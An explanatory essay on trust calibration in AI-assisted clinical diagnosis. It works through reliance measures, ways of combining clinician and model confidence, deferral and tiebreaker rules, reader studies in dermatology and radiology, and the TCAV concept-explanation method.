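# Trust calibration in clinical AI: do human confidence, concept explanations and case retrieval improve diagnosis?

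## What trust calibration in diagnosis means and how it is measured

Clinicians in many specialties now diagnose with the help of AI models, most of which are neural networks that classify images. The model outputs a diagnosis, but the clinician makes the decision and is responsible for it, and the two sometimes disagree. Trust calibration is how closely the clinician's reliance on the model matches the model's reliability, both overall and on the case at hand.

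A dermatologist thinks a dark, slightly uneven spot is probably a harmless mole, but an AI model classifies it as melanoma. She has to decide whether to biopsy it without knowing which of them is right. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if an AI system suggested malignancy. If they found a lesion suspicious and the AI suggested it was benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. This caution is reasonable because a missed melanoma does far more harm than a small scar, but it doesn't help the dermatologist judge whether the model is right about this spot.

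### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's stated attitude towards an AI system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. For example, in the 2025 survey *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 24.6% of Australian dermatologists were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were unwilling. Reliance is what the clinician does with the AI's advice, whether she follows it or keeps or forms a different judgement. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

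A trust score alone cannot show whether the trust was deserved. Suppose two dermatologists both tick six out of seven on "I can trust this system", but one works with a model that is right on 95% of her patients and the other with a model that is right on 60% of his. Telling these cases apart requires knowing each model's accuracy, which the questionnaire does not record.

Trust predicts reliance only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at r = 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, which leaves over 80% of the variation unexplained. How often people follow recommendations also doesn't show whether they were right to do so. People can even perform worse when they trust the AI more. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people who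 received wrong AI predictions did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not solve the problem either, because a person can feel able to judge when a system deserves trust and still be wrong. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a psychological study of October 2026, separates perceived calibration from actual calibration for this reason.

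Few clinical studies have measured performance, attitudes and actions together. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with clinicians. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions such as accepting advice, but only five measured all three. Clinicians who initially had a better opinion of AI generally accepted more of its advice, but no study in the review tested whether that opinion improved their diagnoses.

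### A worked example with 100 lesions

Suppose a dermatologist judges 100 lesions as benign or malignant. The AI is right in 80 of them. Without its help, she is right in 70, made up of 60 of the 80 that the AI gets right and 10 of the 20 that it gets wrong. She gives her own answer first, then sees the AI's and may change hers. She has no reason to change it when they agree, so her final accuracy depends on what she does in the 30 cases where they disagree.

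| Lesions | Doctor alone | AI | She switches to the AI in | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right | – | 60 |
| 20 | wrong | right | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | right | wrong | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | – | 0 |
| **100** | **70** | **80** | **16** | **78** |

She gains 12 correct diagnoses and loses 4, so AI assistance raises her total from 70 to 78. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the clinician and the AI together to be more accurate than the better of the two alone. They don't meet it here, because the AI alone got 80 right. She would have done better by copying it every time. A doctor who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 90, since at least one of them was right in 90 cases.

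I don't think the arithmetic shows that the easier claim is worthless. As long as law and professional ethics leave the final decision to a physician, patients have some reason to care about the difference between 78 and 70, however well the model does alone. But that comparison by itself doesn't show whether doctors choose well between their own diagnosis and the model's or simply defer to a better diagnostician.

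The ceiling in this example depends on the 10 lesions that only the doctor gets right, because those are all she can add to the model. If the AI were also right on every case she got right, perfect choice would give 80, and no improvement in calibration could produce complementarity. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a similar result with crowd workers who predicted people's incomes. Showing the model's confidence helped the workers trust it in the right cases, but this alone did not improve their joint accuracy. Zhang and her co-authors suggest that people may need enough knowledge of their own to make up for the model's errors.

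### Measures of reliance

The formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cover most of the counts that researchers use. Applied to the dermatologist, together with accuracy split by whether the AI was right, they give this:

| Measure | What it counts | Her result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final diagnoses | 78 of 100 |
| Accuracy when the AI is right | The same, in those cases only | 72 of 80 (90%) |
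| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | The same, in those cases only | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Agreement fraction | Final diagnoses that match the AI's | 86 of 100 |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches, where only the AI was right | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Refusals to switch, where only she was right | 6 of 10 (60%) |

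The split by AI correctness is probably the most useful of these measures for a reader of clinical studies. With the AI, the doctor's accuracy rose from 75% to 90% in the cases the AI got right, but fell from 50% to 30% in the cases it got wrong. The overall gain of eight points does not show this twenty-point loss in the cases where a human check is supposed to matter.

Agreement and switching rates are much weaker evidence of calibrated trust, because the same rates can accompany very different accuracy. If the clinician in the example had made all 16 of her switches among the 20 cases where only the AI was right, she would have finished with 86 correct diagnoses, which is complementarity. If she had switched in 6 of those 20 and in all 10 cases where only she was right, she would have finished with 66, fewer than if she had never seen the AI. Her agreement fraction would still be 86% and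 her switch fraction 53% in both scenarios. Switching at random at the same rate would have brought her to about 75, so only about three of her eight extra correct diagnoses come from telling good advice from bad.

"Over-reliance" has two main definitions in the literature. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found them divided almost evenly between the two. The older definition counts every case in which a person ends up with the AI's wrong answer, which gives the dermatologist a rate of 14 out of 20, or 70%. The newer one leaves out the ten lesions she would have got wrong anyway and counts only the correct answers she gave up, which gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, for the same decisions.

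The newer count requires a record of the clinician's initial diagnosis. A human-first design provides one because the clinician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. In an AI-first design, the clinician sees the advice before committing, so there is no independent first answer from which to count switches within the reading. Raees and Papangelis found human-first or similar stepwise designs in 20 of their 22 experiments, and lay participants rather than domain experts in 20. The order itself may change the result. Jackson and colleagues found one clinical study that compared the two orders, and its clinicians performed better when the AI's recommendation came first.

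These measures differed widely between two studies with clinicians. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists each classified 24 sets of lesion images, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. The experiment ran in 2023, and the researchers controlled whether the advice was right. When only the advice was right, the dermatologists adopted it in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When only their own answer was right, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases (86%). They therefore gained 139 correct diagnoses and lost 82 over some 5,350 decisions, a net gain of about one in a hundred, which matches the average improvement the paper reports. Had they adopted all of the advice, the net gain would have been about fifteen in a hundred. This is severe under-reliance, and the 86%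 is weak evidence that the dermatologists could recognize wrong advice, because they also rejected 90% of the advice that would have corrected their errors.

Ear specialists and trainees did almost the opposite in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with the output of an EfficientNet-B4 network. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and in 395 of those (79%) they gave the AI's answer the second time. Junior residents improved the most on the main diagnosis, where their accuracy went from 54.4% to 86.6%. Senior residents started at 65.0% and reached 93.8%, while professors gained only 11 points and finished at 89.7%. The network alone scored 95.0%, so no group reached complementarity on the main diagnosis.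 The professors accepted the AI's advice least often and finished below the senior residents.

The three-month gap makes the individual changes harder to interpret. The clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, but the AI had contradicted the first diagnosis in only 13 of those 46. In the other 33, the AI agreed with the clinician's correct diagnosis, and the clinician still gave a wrong answer the second time. Over-reliance can't explain these 33 changes. People are inconsistent from one reading to the next, which may well explain some of the 384 corrections too.

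### Measures of accuracy and confidence

Plain accuracy is misleading when one diagnosis is rare. If 10 of 100 lesions are melanomas, a doctor who calls every lesion benign scores 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for each diagnosis, so she scores 50%, the average of 0% on the melanomas and 100% on the benign lesions. For tasks with many possible diagnoses, researchers often report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases where the first-ranked diagnosis is correct, and top-3 accuracy, the share where the correct diagnosis is among the first three. An AI system that adds the correct disease third on a doctor's list improves top-3 accuracy but not top-1 accuracy.

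Confidence is how sure the clinician or the model is of a diagnosis. For a model, it is normally the probability assigned to its most likely answer, which is how Zhang and colleagues define it. Confidence calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of correct diagnoses. About 80% of the diagnoses a doctor gives with 80% confidence should turn out correct. A simple summary measure is the over–under index, which is mean confidence minus mean accuracy and appears in the 2026 randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. It runs from −1 for complete underconfidence to +1 for complete overconfidence. A dermatologist who is right in 70% of cases and 80% sure on average scores +0.10.

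A doctor can score zero on that index and still give confidence ratings that don't help decide whom to believe. If she reports 70% confidence about every lesion and is right about 70 of 100, she is not overconfident, but her confidence doesn't indicate which 30 she got wrong. Studies therefore also report the correlation between confidence and correctness, which shows whether people are more confident when they are right. Any rule that merges the clinician's confidence with the model's depends on this correlation.

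Clinicians and lay people use their confidence in their own answers to decide whether to accept AI advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting conflicting AI advice. How well people's confidence matches their accuracy determines whether this habit protects them from bad advice or leads them to reject good advice.

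### Explanations and the hope behind them

If a doctor can't tell from the bare diagnosis whether the model is right, perhaps she can tell from its reasons. Four kinds of explanation are common in diagnostic AI:

- A concept-based explanation uses terms that clinicians use, such as "fused glands" or "microaneurysms", and the best-known method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), scores how often such a concept pushes the model towards a given diagnosis.
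- Case retrieval, or content-based image retrieval (CBIR), shows past cases that the model finds similar to the present one.
- A heat map, for example one made with the Grad-CAM method, is a coloured overlay that marks the image regions that most influenced the model's output.
- Written reasons are a short argument for the diagnosis in ordinary language, which today usually comes from a large language model.

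All four rest on the hope that an explanation will look worse when the model is wrong. The heat map would highlight a ruler beside the mole, the retrieved cases would have diagnoses that differ from one another, or the written reasons would mention a border that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues suggested that when a model is unsure, a list of each feature's contribution might show no feature standing out, and so look ambivalent enough to make the reader cautious. In their 2020 experiment, such explanations had no perceivable effect on trust calibration. Written reasons have a further problem because fluent output can convey unjustified certainty, as Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*.

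This hope can be tested. An explanation that works as a warning should make people follow the AI less when it is wrong, but not when it is right. Higher overall accuracy doesn't show this, since anything that makes people follow a mostly correct model more often will raise accuracy. Higher confidence doesn't show it either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, explanations made participants more confident in their answers while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. Results need to be separated by whether the AI was right, because an overall measure of reliance can improve without evidence that people are better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference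 well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

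## Combining clinician and model confidence by formula

Explanations are one way to help a clinician choose between her own diagnosis and the model's. A formula can make the choice instead. The clinician and the model each record a diagnosis and a confidence without seeing the other's, and the formula combines them. Researchers can test such formulas on diagnoses that clinicians have already made, without persuading anyone to change her mind. The result shows how much useful information the two opinions contain together.

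### The log-odds rule

If the two judges are independent and well calibrated, the right formula is:

logit(p) = logit(p_human) + logit(p_model) − logit(base rate)

Here p is the merged probability of melanoma, and the base rate is the share of melanomas among the lesions in question. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is ln 4, or about 1.39.

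The formula applies Bayes' theorem to two sources of evidence, the clinician and the model. Before anyone looks at a lesion, the odds of melanoma are the base-rate odds. The clinician's observations multiply these odds by one factor, and the model's findings multiply them by another. If the clinician is calibrated, her stated odds equal the base-rate odds times her factor, and the same is true of the model. Multiplying the clinician's odds by the model's therefore counts the base rate twice, so the last term removes it once.

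When the base rate is 50%, the last term is zero. If the clinician puts the chance of melanoma at 90% and the model's estimate is 20%, her odds are 9, the model's are 0.25, and the product is 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. But if she is overconfident, and only 70% of the lesions she rates at 90% turn out to be melanomas, her odds should be 7 to 3. The product is then 0.58 and the merged probability is 37%, so benign becomes the more likely diagnosis even though neither rating has changed. She should probably still biopsy at 37%, because a missed melanoma is so much worse than a scar, but if the two mistakes were about equally harmful, correcting for her overconfidence would change the decision.

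A base rate of 50% simplifies the arithmetic but is far from what a clinic would see. If 10% of the lesions are melanomas, the model's 20% is twice the usual risk, so it counts as evidence for melanoma, though a dermatologist could easily read it as reassuring. Combining it with the clinician's 90% gives 95%.

### Evidence counted twice

Independence here means that among melanomas, the clinician's rating doesn't help predict the model's, and the same holds among benign lesions. A clinician and a model assessing the same photograph will rarely meet this condition. Suppose both put the chance of melanoma at 80%, again with a base rate of 50%. The rule gives 94%. But if both relied entirely on the same ragged border, the second opinion added no information and the right answer is still 80%.

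Most real pairs of judges make partly correlated errors. If the two judges are equally skilled and their errors follow a normal distribution, dividing the sum of their logits by one plus the correlation between their errors corrects for this. Two ratings of 80% then combine to 88% at a correlation of 0.4, and to 84% at 0.7.

In the cancer-diagnosis experiment *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), this overlap removed about two thirds of the possible gain from voting. Participants who worked without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average, and majority votes of simulated committees raised this to 70.5%. With independent errors, the votes would have been right 75.6% of the time. Participants who had AI help while they diagnosed shared fewer errors, and their committees gained more from voting.

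### When a merged diagnosis beats the better judge

Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses and the model is more accurate than the clinician. The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person in this position can improve her accuracy just by always following the model. To do better than the model, a rule has to override it in some of the cases where the two disagree. Exactly one of them is right in each of those cases, so overriding improves on the model's accuracy only in a group of cases where the clinician is right more than half the time.

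The dermatologist's confidence has to identify the disagreements in which she is right more often than the AI. In the earlier example, she was right in 10 of her 30 disagreements with it. If she was very sure in 10 of the 30 and right in 7 of those, letting her override the AI in those 10 cases would raise the total from 80 correct diagnoses to 84. If she was right in only 4 of them, the total would fall to 78. Whether she is overconfident on average matters less, because a formula can correct for that.

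It also matters how much the two judges' errors overlap and how far apart their accuracies are, and these two things interact. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how accurate the best possible combination of two correlated judges is. Write h for the clinician's ability to separate the right diagnosis from the wrong ones, m for the model's, and ρ for the correlation between their scores once the true diagnosis is fixed. The squared ability of the pair is:

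(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

If the model is the stronger judge, this exceeds the model's own m² by (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²). So the clinician adds nothing at all when h = ρm. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, a clinician with half the model's ability is dead weight. For a choice between two diagnoses, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Clinician alone | Model alone | Best combination, no correlation | Best combination, correlation 0.33 |
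|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| 70% | 95% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 95% | 98.1% | 96.6% |

Steyvers and colleagues' data suggest a correlation of roughly 0.33 between a person and a machine, and roughly 0.62 between two people. At 0.62, the clinician in the top row would add nothing to the model's 80%. All of these numbers are upper limits, because they assume that both judges give finely graded, calibrated confidence and that whoever sets up the formula knows the correlation.

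The table also shows why clinicians contribute less as models improve. A clinician can only correct the model's errors, which fall from 20 in every 100 cases when the model is right 80% of the time to 5 when it is right 95% of the time. The remaining errors are also harder to find. If errors are independent, a clinician who is right in 70% of cases will disagree with the 95% model in about 32 cases out of 100 and be right in 3 or 4 of them. The formula would have to use her confidence to identify the roughly one disagreement in nine where she is right.

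The clinician can still contribute when she has evidence that the model lacks. If she can feel the lesion, or the patient tells her that it bled last week, she may be right about cases that look harmless in a photograph. Even then, she can't raise accuracy by more than the model's error rate.

### Simpler rules

With two possible diagnoses, a base rate of 50% and two calibrated judges, following whoever is more confident always picks the same diagnosis as adding up logits. In the example above, the clinician is 90% sure of melanoma and the model is 80% sure of a benign mole, so the rule picks melanoma. If her 90% is corrected to 70%, it picks benign. The rule doesn't provide a merged probability, which a dermatologist needs if she wants to biopsy at some level of risk well below 50%. It also picks an overconfident clinician's diagnosis too often when she and the model disagree.

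Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% in the same example, or 43% if the model's probability gets double weight. An average is never more extreme than the more extreme of the two probabilities. Two ratings of 80% average to 80%, which is correct if both are based on exactly the same evidence and too low if they aren't. Averaging is therefore fairly safe when nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps.

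A third approach is to learn the weights from past cases, as Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) did with logistic regression in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Each judge's confidence is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The regression fits one weight for the human, one for the machine, and a constant. If the inputs are logits, the log-odds rule is the special case in which both weights are 1 and the constant removes the base rate.

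Fitted weights can correct for both miscalibrated confidence and overlapping evidence. If a clinician is right only 70% of the time when she reports 90% confidence, a weight of about 0.39 on her logit corrects the difference. Fitting also lowers the weights when the clinician and the model rely on overlapping evidence, so nobody has to measure the overlap separately. However, it requires past cases with confirmed diagnoses. Few clinicians have a long enough record of such cases, so researchers usually fit one weight for everybody, and an unusually overconfident doctor gets the same weight as a cautious colleague.

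### Tests on pictures and neuroscience abstracts

The two tests that combine people's stated confidence with a machine's are not clinical. In one, Steyvers and colleagues asked 145 people to sort noisy photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as chairs, boats and bears, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image networks, including AlexNet and VGG-19, sorted the same photographs. The set contained 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise, and the people gave almost 29,000 answers.

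People and machines made noticeably different mistakes. On the clearest pictures, the correlation between a person and a machine was about 0.4, against about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Mixed pairs therefore did well, but mostly when the two partners were about equally accurate. AlexNet, which was weak on its own, sometimes added less to a person than another person did. (Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for a mixed pair that beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is a different test from beating the better single judge.)

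They also removed the people's and the machines' confidence ratings from the calculation in turn, to measure how much each contributed. On the noisiest pictures, the full method was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 73.8% without the people's ratings and 70.1% without the machines'. On the clearest pictures, the three figures were 93.3%, 92.8% and 91.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the people, because a machine gave a probability for each of the 16 categories while a person gave a single rating on a three-step scale. The people's ratings added only half a point to one point of accuracy, but asking for them takes almost no effort.

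When Yáñez and colleagues ran their regression on the noisier of these images, dropping confidence made no difference to human-machine teams, and machine-only teams did slightly better without it. The teams gained from having two votes, and weighting those votes by confidence added nothing. So even on the same data, the value of confidence seems to depend on the method.

Confidence played a larger role in their other task, BrainBench, in which the reader sees two versions of a neuroscience abstract and has to say which one reports the real results. The 171 neuroscience experts each judged three of 100 such pairs and rated their confidence on a slider. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each chose the version whose text was more predictable to it, and the size of the difference in predictability served as its confidence.

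The experts were right in about 70% of cases. Their accuracy was 63% when they set the confidence slider in the bottom third, 67% in the middle third and 82% in the top third, so their confidence was informative mainly when it was high. The language models were more accurate than the experts overall, but adding an expert improved every team of models. When confidence was left out, adding an expert no longer reliably helped.

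Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were better than the experts but not the best available, because people might have nothing to add to a vastly superior model. That choice makes sense for testing the method, but it makes the result weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger than Llama 2.

### Physicians pooled with language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of recorded diagnoses among the medical studies. Zöller and colleagues took 2,133 vignettes (short written cases with symptoms, history and test results) from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise on cases, along with 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses that physicians had entered there. They then asked Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B each to give the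 five most probable diagnoses for every case.

Free-text answers are harder to merge than probabilities. The researchers first matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that synonyms counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then received points from every list it appeared on: full points for first place, half for second, a third for third, and so on. The points from each list were multiplied by a weight based on that source's accuracy on a separate set of cases, with all physicians sharing one weight. The calculation did not use anyone's stated confidence, although the order of a list carries some of the same information.

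Four of the five language models outperformed the average physician. Combining any of the five with a single physician still gave better results than either alone, which is complementarity in the strict sense. Adding a physician improved the best model the least.

Zöller and colleagues also found that individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and language models in 34% to 54%. Multiplying out their percentages gives the share of all cases in which only the model or only the physician listed the correct diagnosis. With the weakest model, only the model listed it in about 15% of cases and only the physician in about 20%. With the strongest, the figures were about 25% and 10%. Physicians added less to the strongest model partly because it missed fewer cases, but they also listed the correct diagnosis in a smaller share of the cases it missed, 30% compared with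 38% for the weakest. The cases that a strong model misses seem to be somewhat harder for physicians too.

The study used models from 2023 and early 2024, so the 10% is already out of date, and the trend suggests that it would be lower today. How much lower depends on whether physicians and models still make different errors, as they did in this study. Language models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, so a second model was a poorer check on the first than a physician was.

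The choice of cases may also make pooling look more effective than it would be in practice. The platform's editors choose vignettes partly for their teaching value, which probably excludes many of the routine cases seen in an ordinary clinic. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard their gains as an upper bound. The physicians and models also worked from the same text, so the physicians couldn't use anything they would have noticed only by seeing the patient in person.

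### Deferral

A deferral rule assigns each case to either the model or a clinician instead of merging their answers, usually by a threshold on the model's confidence. This can save clinicians a great deal of time, but no one checks the model's confident mistakes.

Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, built an early system of this kind with a DenseNet-169 network and a public collection of skin images in seven categories. They ran the network many times on each image, switching off random parts each time so that its output varied, and averaged the results. They treated a case as uncertain when the average was spread over several diagnoses. Averaging alone raised accuracy from 81.35% to 83.59%. With 35% of the cases referred to physicians, the accuracy of the whole workflow reached 90%.

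Mobiny and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at how often the confident predictions were right and how many of the wrong predictions the system flagged as uncertain. The first measure can be high even when the second is low. For example, if a network is confident about 90 of 100 lesions and right about 86 of those, its confident predictions are 96% accurate. But if it is wrong about only 2 of the 10 lesions it flags as uncertain, then 4 of its 6 mistakes reach the patient without a physician's review.

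More recent systems also account for the clinician's strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes one that grades liver fibrosis, or scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the neural network was better at early fibrosis. A separate decision model chose between them, which reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. The system performed about as well as elastography, a scan that measures liver stiffness. Its developers cite CoDoC, a 2023 deferral system by Dvijotham and colleagues that also relies on the AI's confidence scores.

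Deferral is the easiest of these rules for the clinician because she doesn't have to rate her confidence, but it relies more on the model's confidence being reliable. If the model is most confident where it has learned something false, such as that a ruler in the photograph means cancer, a confidence threshold will keep those cases from reaching the clinician.

### A second clinician as tiebreaker

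Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule that doesn't use confidence ratings. A person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this rule with recorded judgments from ten datasets, including two on skin cancer and two on lesions in colonoscopy. They compared its accuracy with that of people in the same datasets who had received AI advice directly. The datasets contained about 41,800 judgments in all.

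The tiebreaker rule was more accurate than direct advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, because people rarely change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people took its advice in 34% of cases, while an independent tiebreaker chose the AI's answer in 71%. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases, but the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer in 47%. As a result, when the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than direct advice and about 17 points less accurate than people without any AI.

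On average, asking a second person to break the tie did roughly as well as copying the AI every time, so it didn't achieve complementarity. In every 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13, so copying it would have gained people about 8 correct answers. By the rates above, the tiebreaker also gained them about 8, while direct advice gained them between 4 and 5.

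The 47% also illustrates shared errors. If the tiebreakers' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would reject its wrong answers about as often as they accept its right ones. But they rejected fewer than half of its wrong answers, presumably because whatever misled the AI often misled them too.

The rule also becomes less accurate than the model alone once the model is much better than the clinicians. By Berger and colleagues' formula, which assumes independent errors, two clinicians who are each right in 70% of cases reach 83% together with a model that is right in 80%. With a model that is right in 95%, they reach 89%, because a clinician who is right 70% of the time settles every disagreement. A more skilled tiebreaker helps: when Berger and colleagues paired the weakest third of participants with a tiebreaker from the strongest third, accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than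 the weak participants achieved with AI advice. A hospital could let residents make the first diagnosis and call in a senior physician when the model disagrees. Such disagreements came up in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

None of these medical calculations tests the log-odds rule. Zöller and colleagues used past accuracy and rank, Berger and colleagues counted votes, and the deferral systems relied on the model's uncertainty. The evidence that a person's stated confidence improves a merged answer comes from studies that used noisy pictures and neuroscience abstracts, and it is mixed. Reader studies could easily collect the missing data by asking for confidence as a percentage with each diagnosis.

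### Radiologists who combine for themselves

Clinicians usually combine the model's output with their own judgment in their heads. To do this well, they have to tell good advice from bad and accept about the right amount of it. Berger and colleagues separated these two abilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments. Their average acceptance rates, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice, correspond to a discrimination score of about 0.4, where 0 means that people can't tell the two apart. The rates also show a strong general reluctance to take advice. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment were even more reluctant, taking only 10% of the advice that would have corrected them.

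Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied a task that comes close to meeting the formula's conditions. They analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists looked at chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings. For some cases, the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, without any explanation. They had trained beforehand with examples of the AI's predictions. The study measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and a reference probability.

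Having two probabilities helped the radiologists little on average. Yu and colleagues split them into two groups by experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools. The average error fell by less than 0.1 points in both groups, with margins of uncertainty several times as large. But the effect varied between individuals. After a correction for chance variation, error fell by 0.47 points in the half who benefited more and rose by 0.36 points in the other half. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

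Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools didn't predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Their accuracy without AI didn't predict it reliably either, which contradicts the common finding that AI helps the weakest readers most.

Yu and colleagues show how that finding can arise by accident. A radiologist who has a bad day without AI will look weak, and will probably do better the next time with or without help. If researchers use the same cases to measure her initial skill and her improvement, this chance improvement looks like a benefit of AI. When Yu and colleagues deliberately made this mistake with their own data, they found a strong and highly significant relationship between skill and improvement. When they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer significant. Any study that sorts clinicians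 by their unaided score and then reports who gained most needs this check.

The quality of the AI's advice in each case mattered much more than the radiologist's characteristics. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, it increased their error by 16.8 points, roughly a fifth of the AI's own error. Errors this large were rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the accurate group. But even the next most accurate group of predictions increased radiologists' error by 1.5 points.

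Radiologists also generally did better when the AI's probability was too low than when it was too high by the same amount, and a probability that was moderately too low even improved their estimates. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this, because the AI's probability correlates with how sick the patient is and with what the radiologist would have thought anyway. The link between AI error and harm was also less clear when they measured how well radiologists ranked patients with a finding above patients without it. On the main measure, though, radiologists could not consistently recognise the predictions they should have ignored, and a probability alone gave them little help in doing so.

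## How TCAV works and what technical tests say about it

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method that aims to explain a network's predictions in terms clinicians know, such as irregular streaks in a mole. A probability doesn't show what a prediction is based on, and the network represents an image only as pixel values and thousands of unnamed internal numbers. TCAV works on an already trained network, without retraining it.

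### The algorithm

Suppose the developer of a skin cancer model wants to know whether irregular streaks push it towards melanoma. She goes through these steps:

1. She collects images that show irregular streaks and a second set of random images. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' examples.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer, which are the numbers that its units output for each image. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit.
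3. She fits a linear classifier, which separates the streak points from the random ones with a flat boundary.
4. She takes the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the streak side, and scales it to length one. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
5. For each image in a set of melanomas, she computes how fast the network's melanoma output would rise if the activations moved a tiny step along the CAV. This rate is the directional derivative.
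6. She reports the share of melanomas with a positive derivative. This is the TCAV score.

The derivative for an image x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the layer's activations, h for the part of the network that turns them into the melanoma output, and v for the CAV. The gradient ∇h lists how much the output changes with each unit. In a layer with only two units, a gradient of (0.5, 0.125) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.4. Strengthening the concept a little would therefore raise the melanoma output for this image.

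If five melanomas have derivatives of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, four of the five are positive and the TCAV score is 0.8. This doesn't mean that streaks account for 80% of the diagnosis, or that 80% of melanomas have streaks. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, not its size. If the 0.4 were 40, the score would still be 0.8, but if the 0.05 were −0.05, it would fall to 0.6.

Any two sets of images produce some CAV, even if both are random, so the developer also needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. In their experiments on everyday photographs, this test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras. Other researchers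 compare the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images.

The test is fairly easy to pass. If scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5. That result is highly significant, even though the concept pushes barely more than half of the images towards the class.

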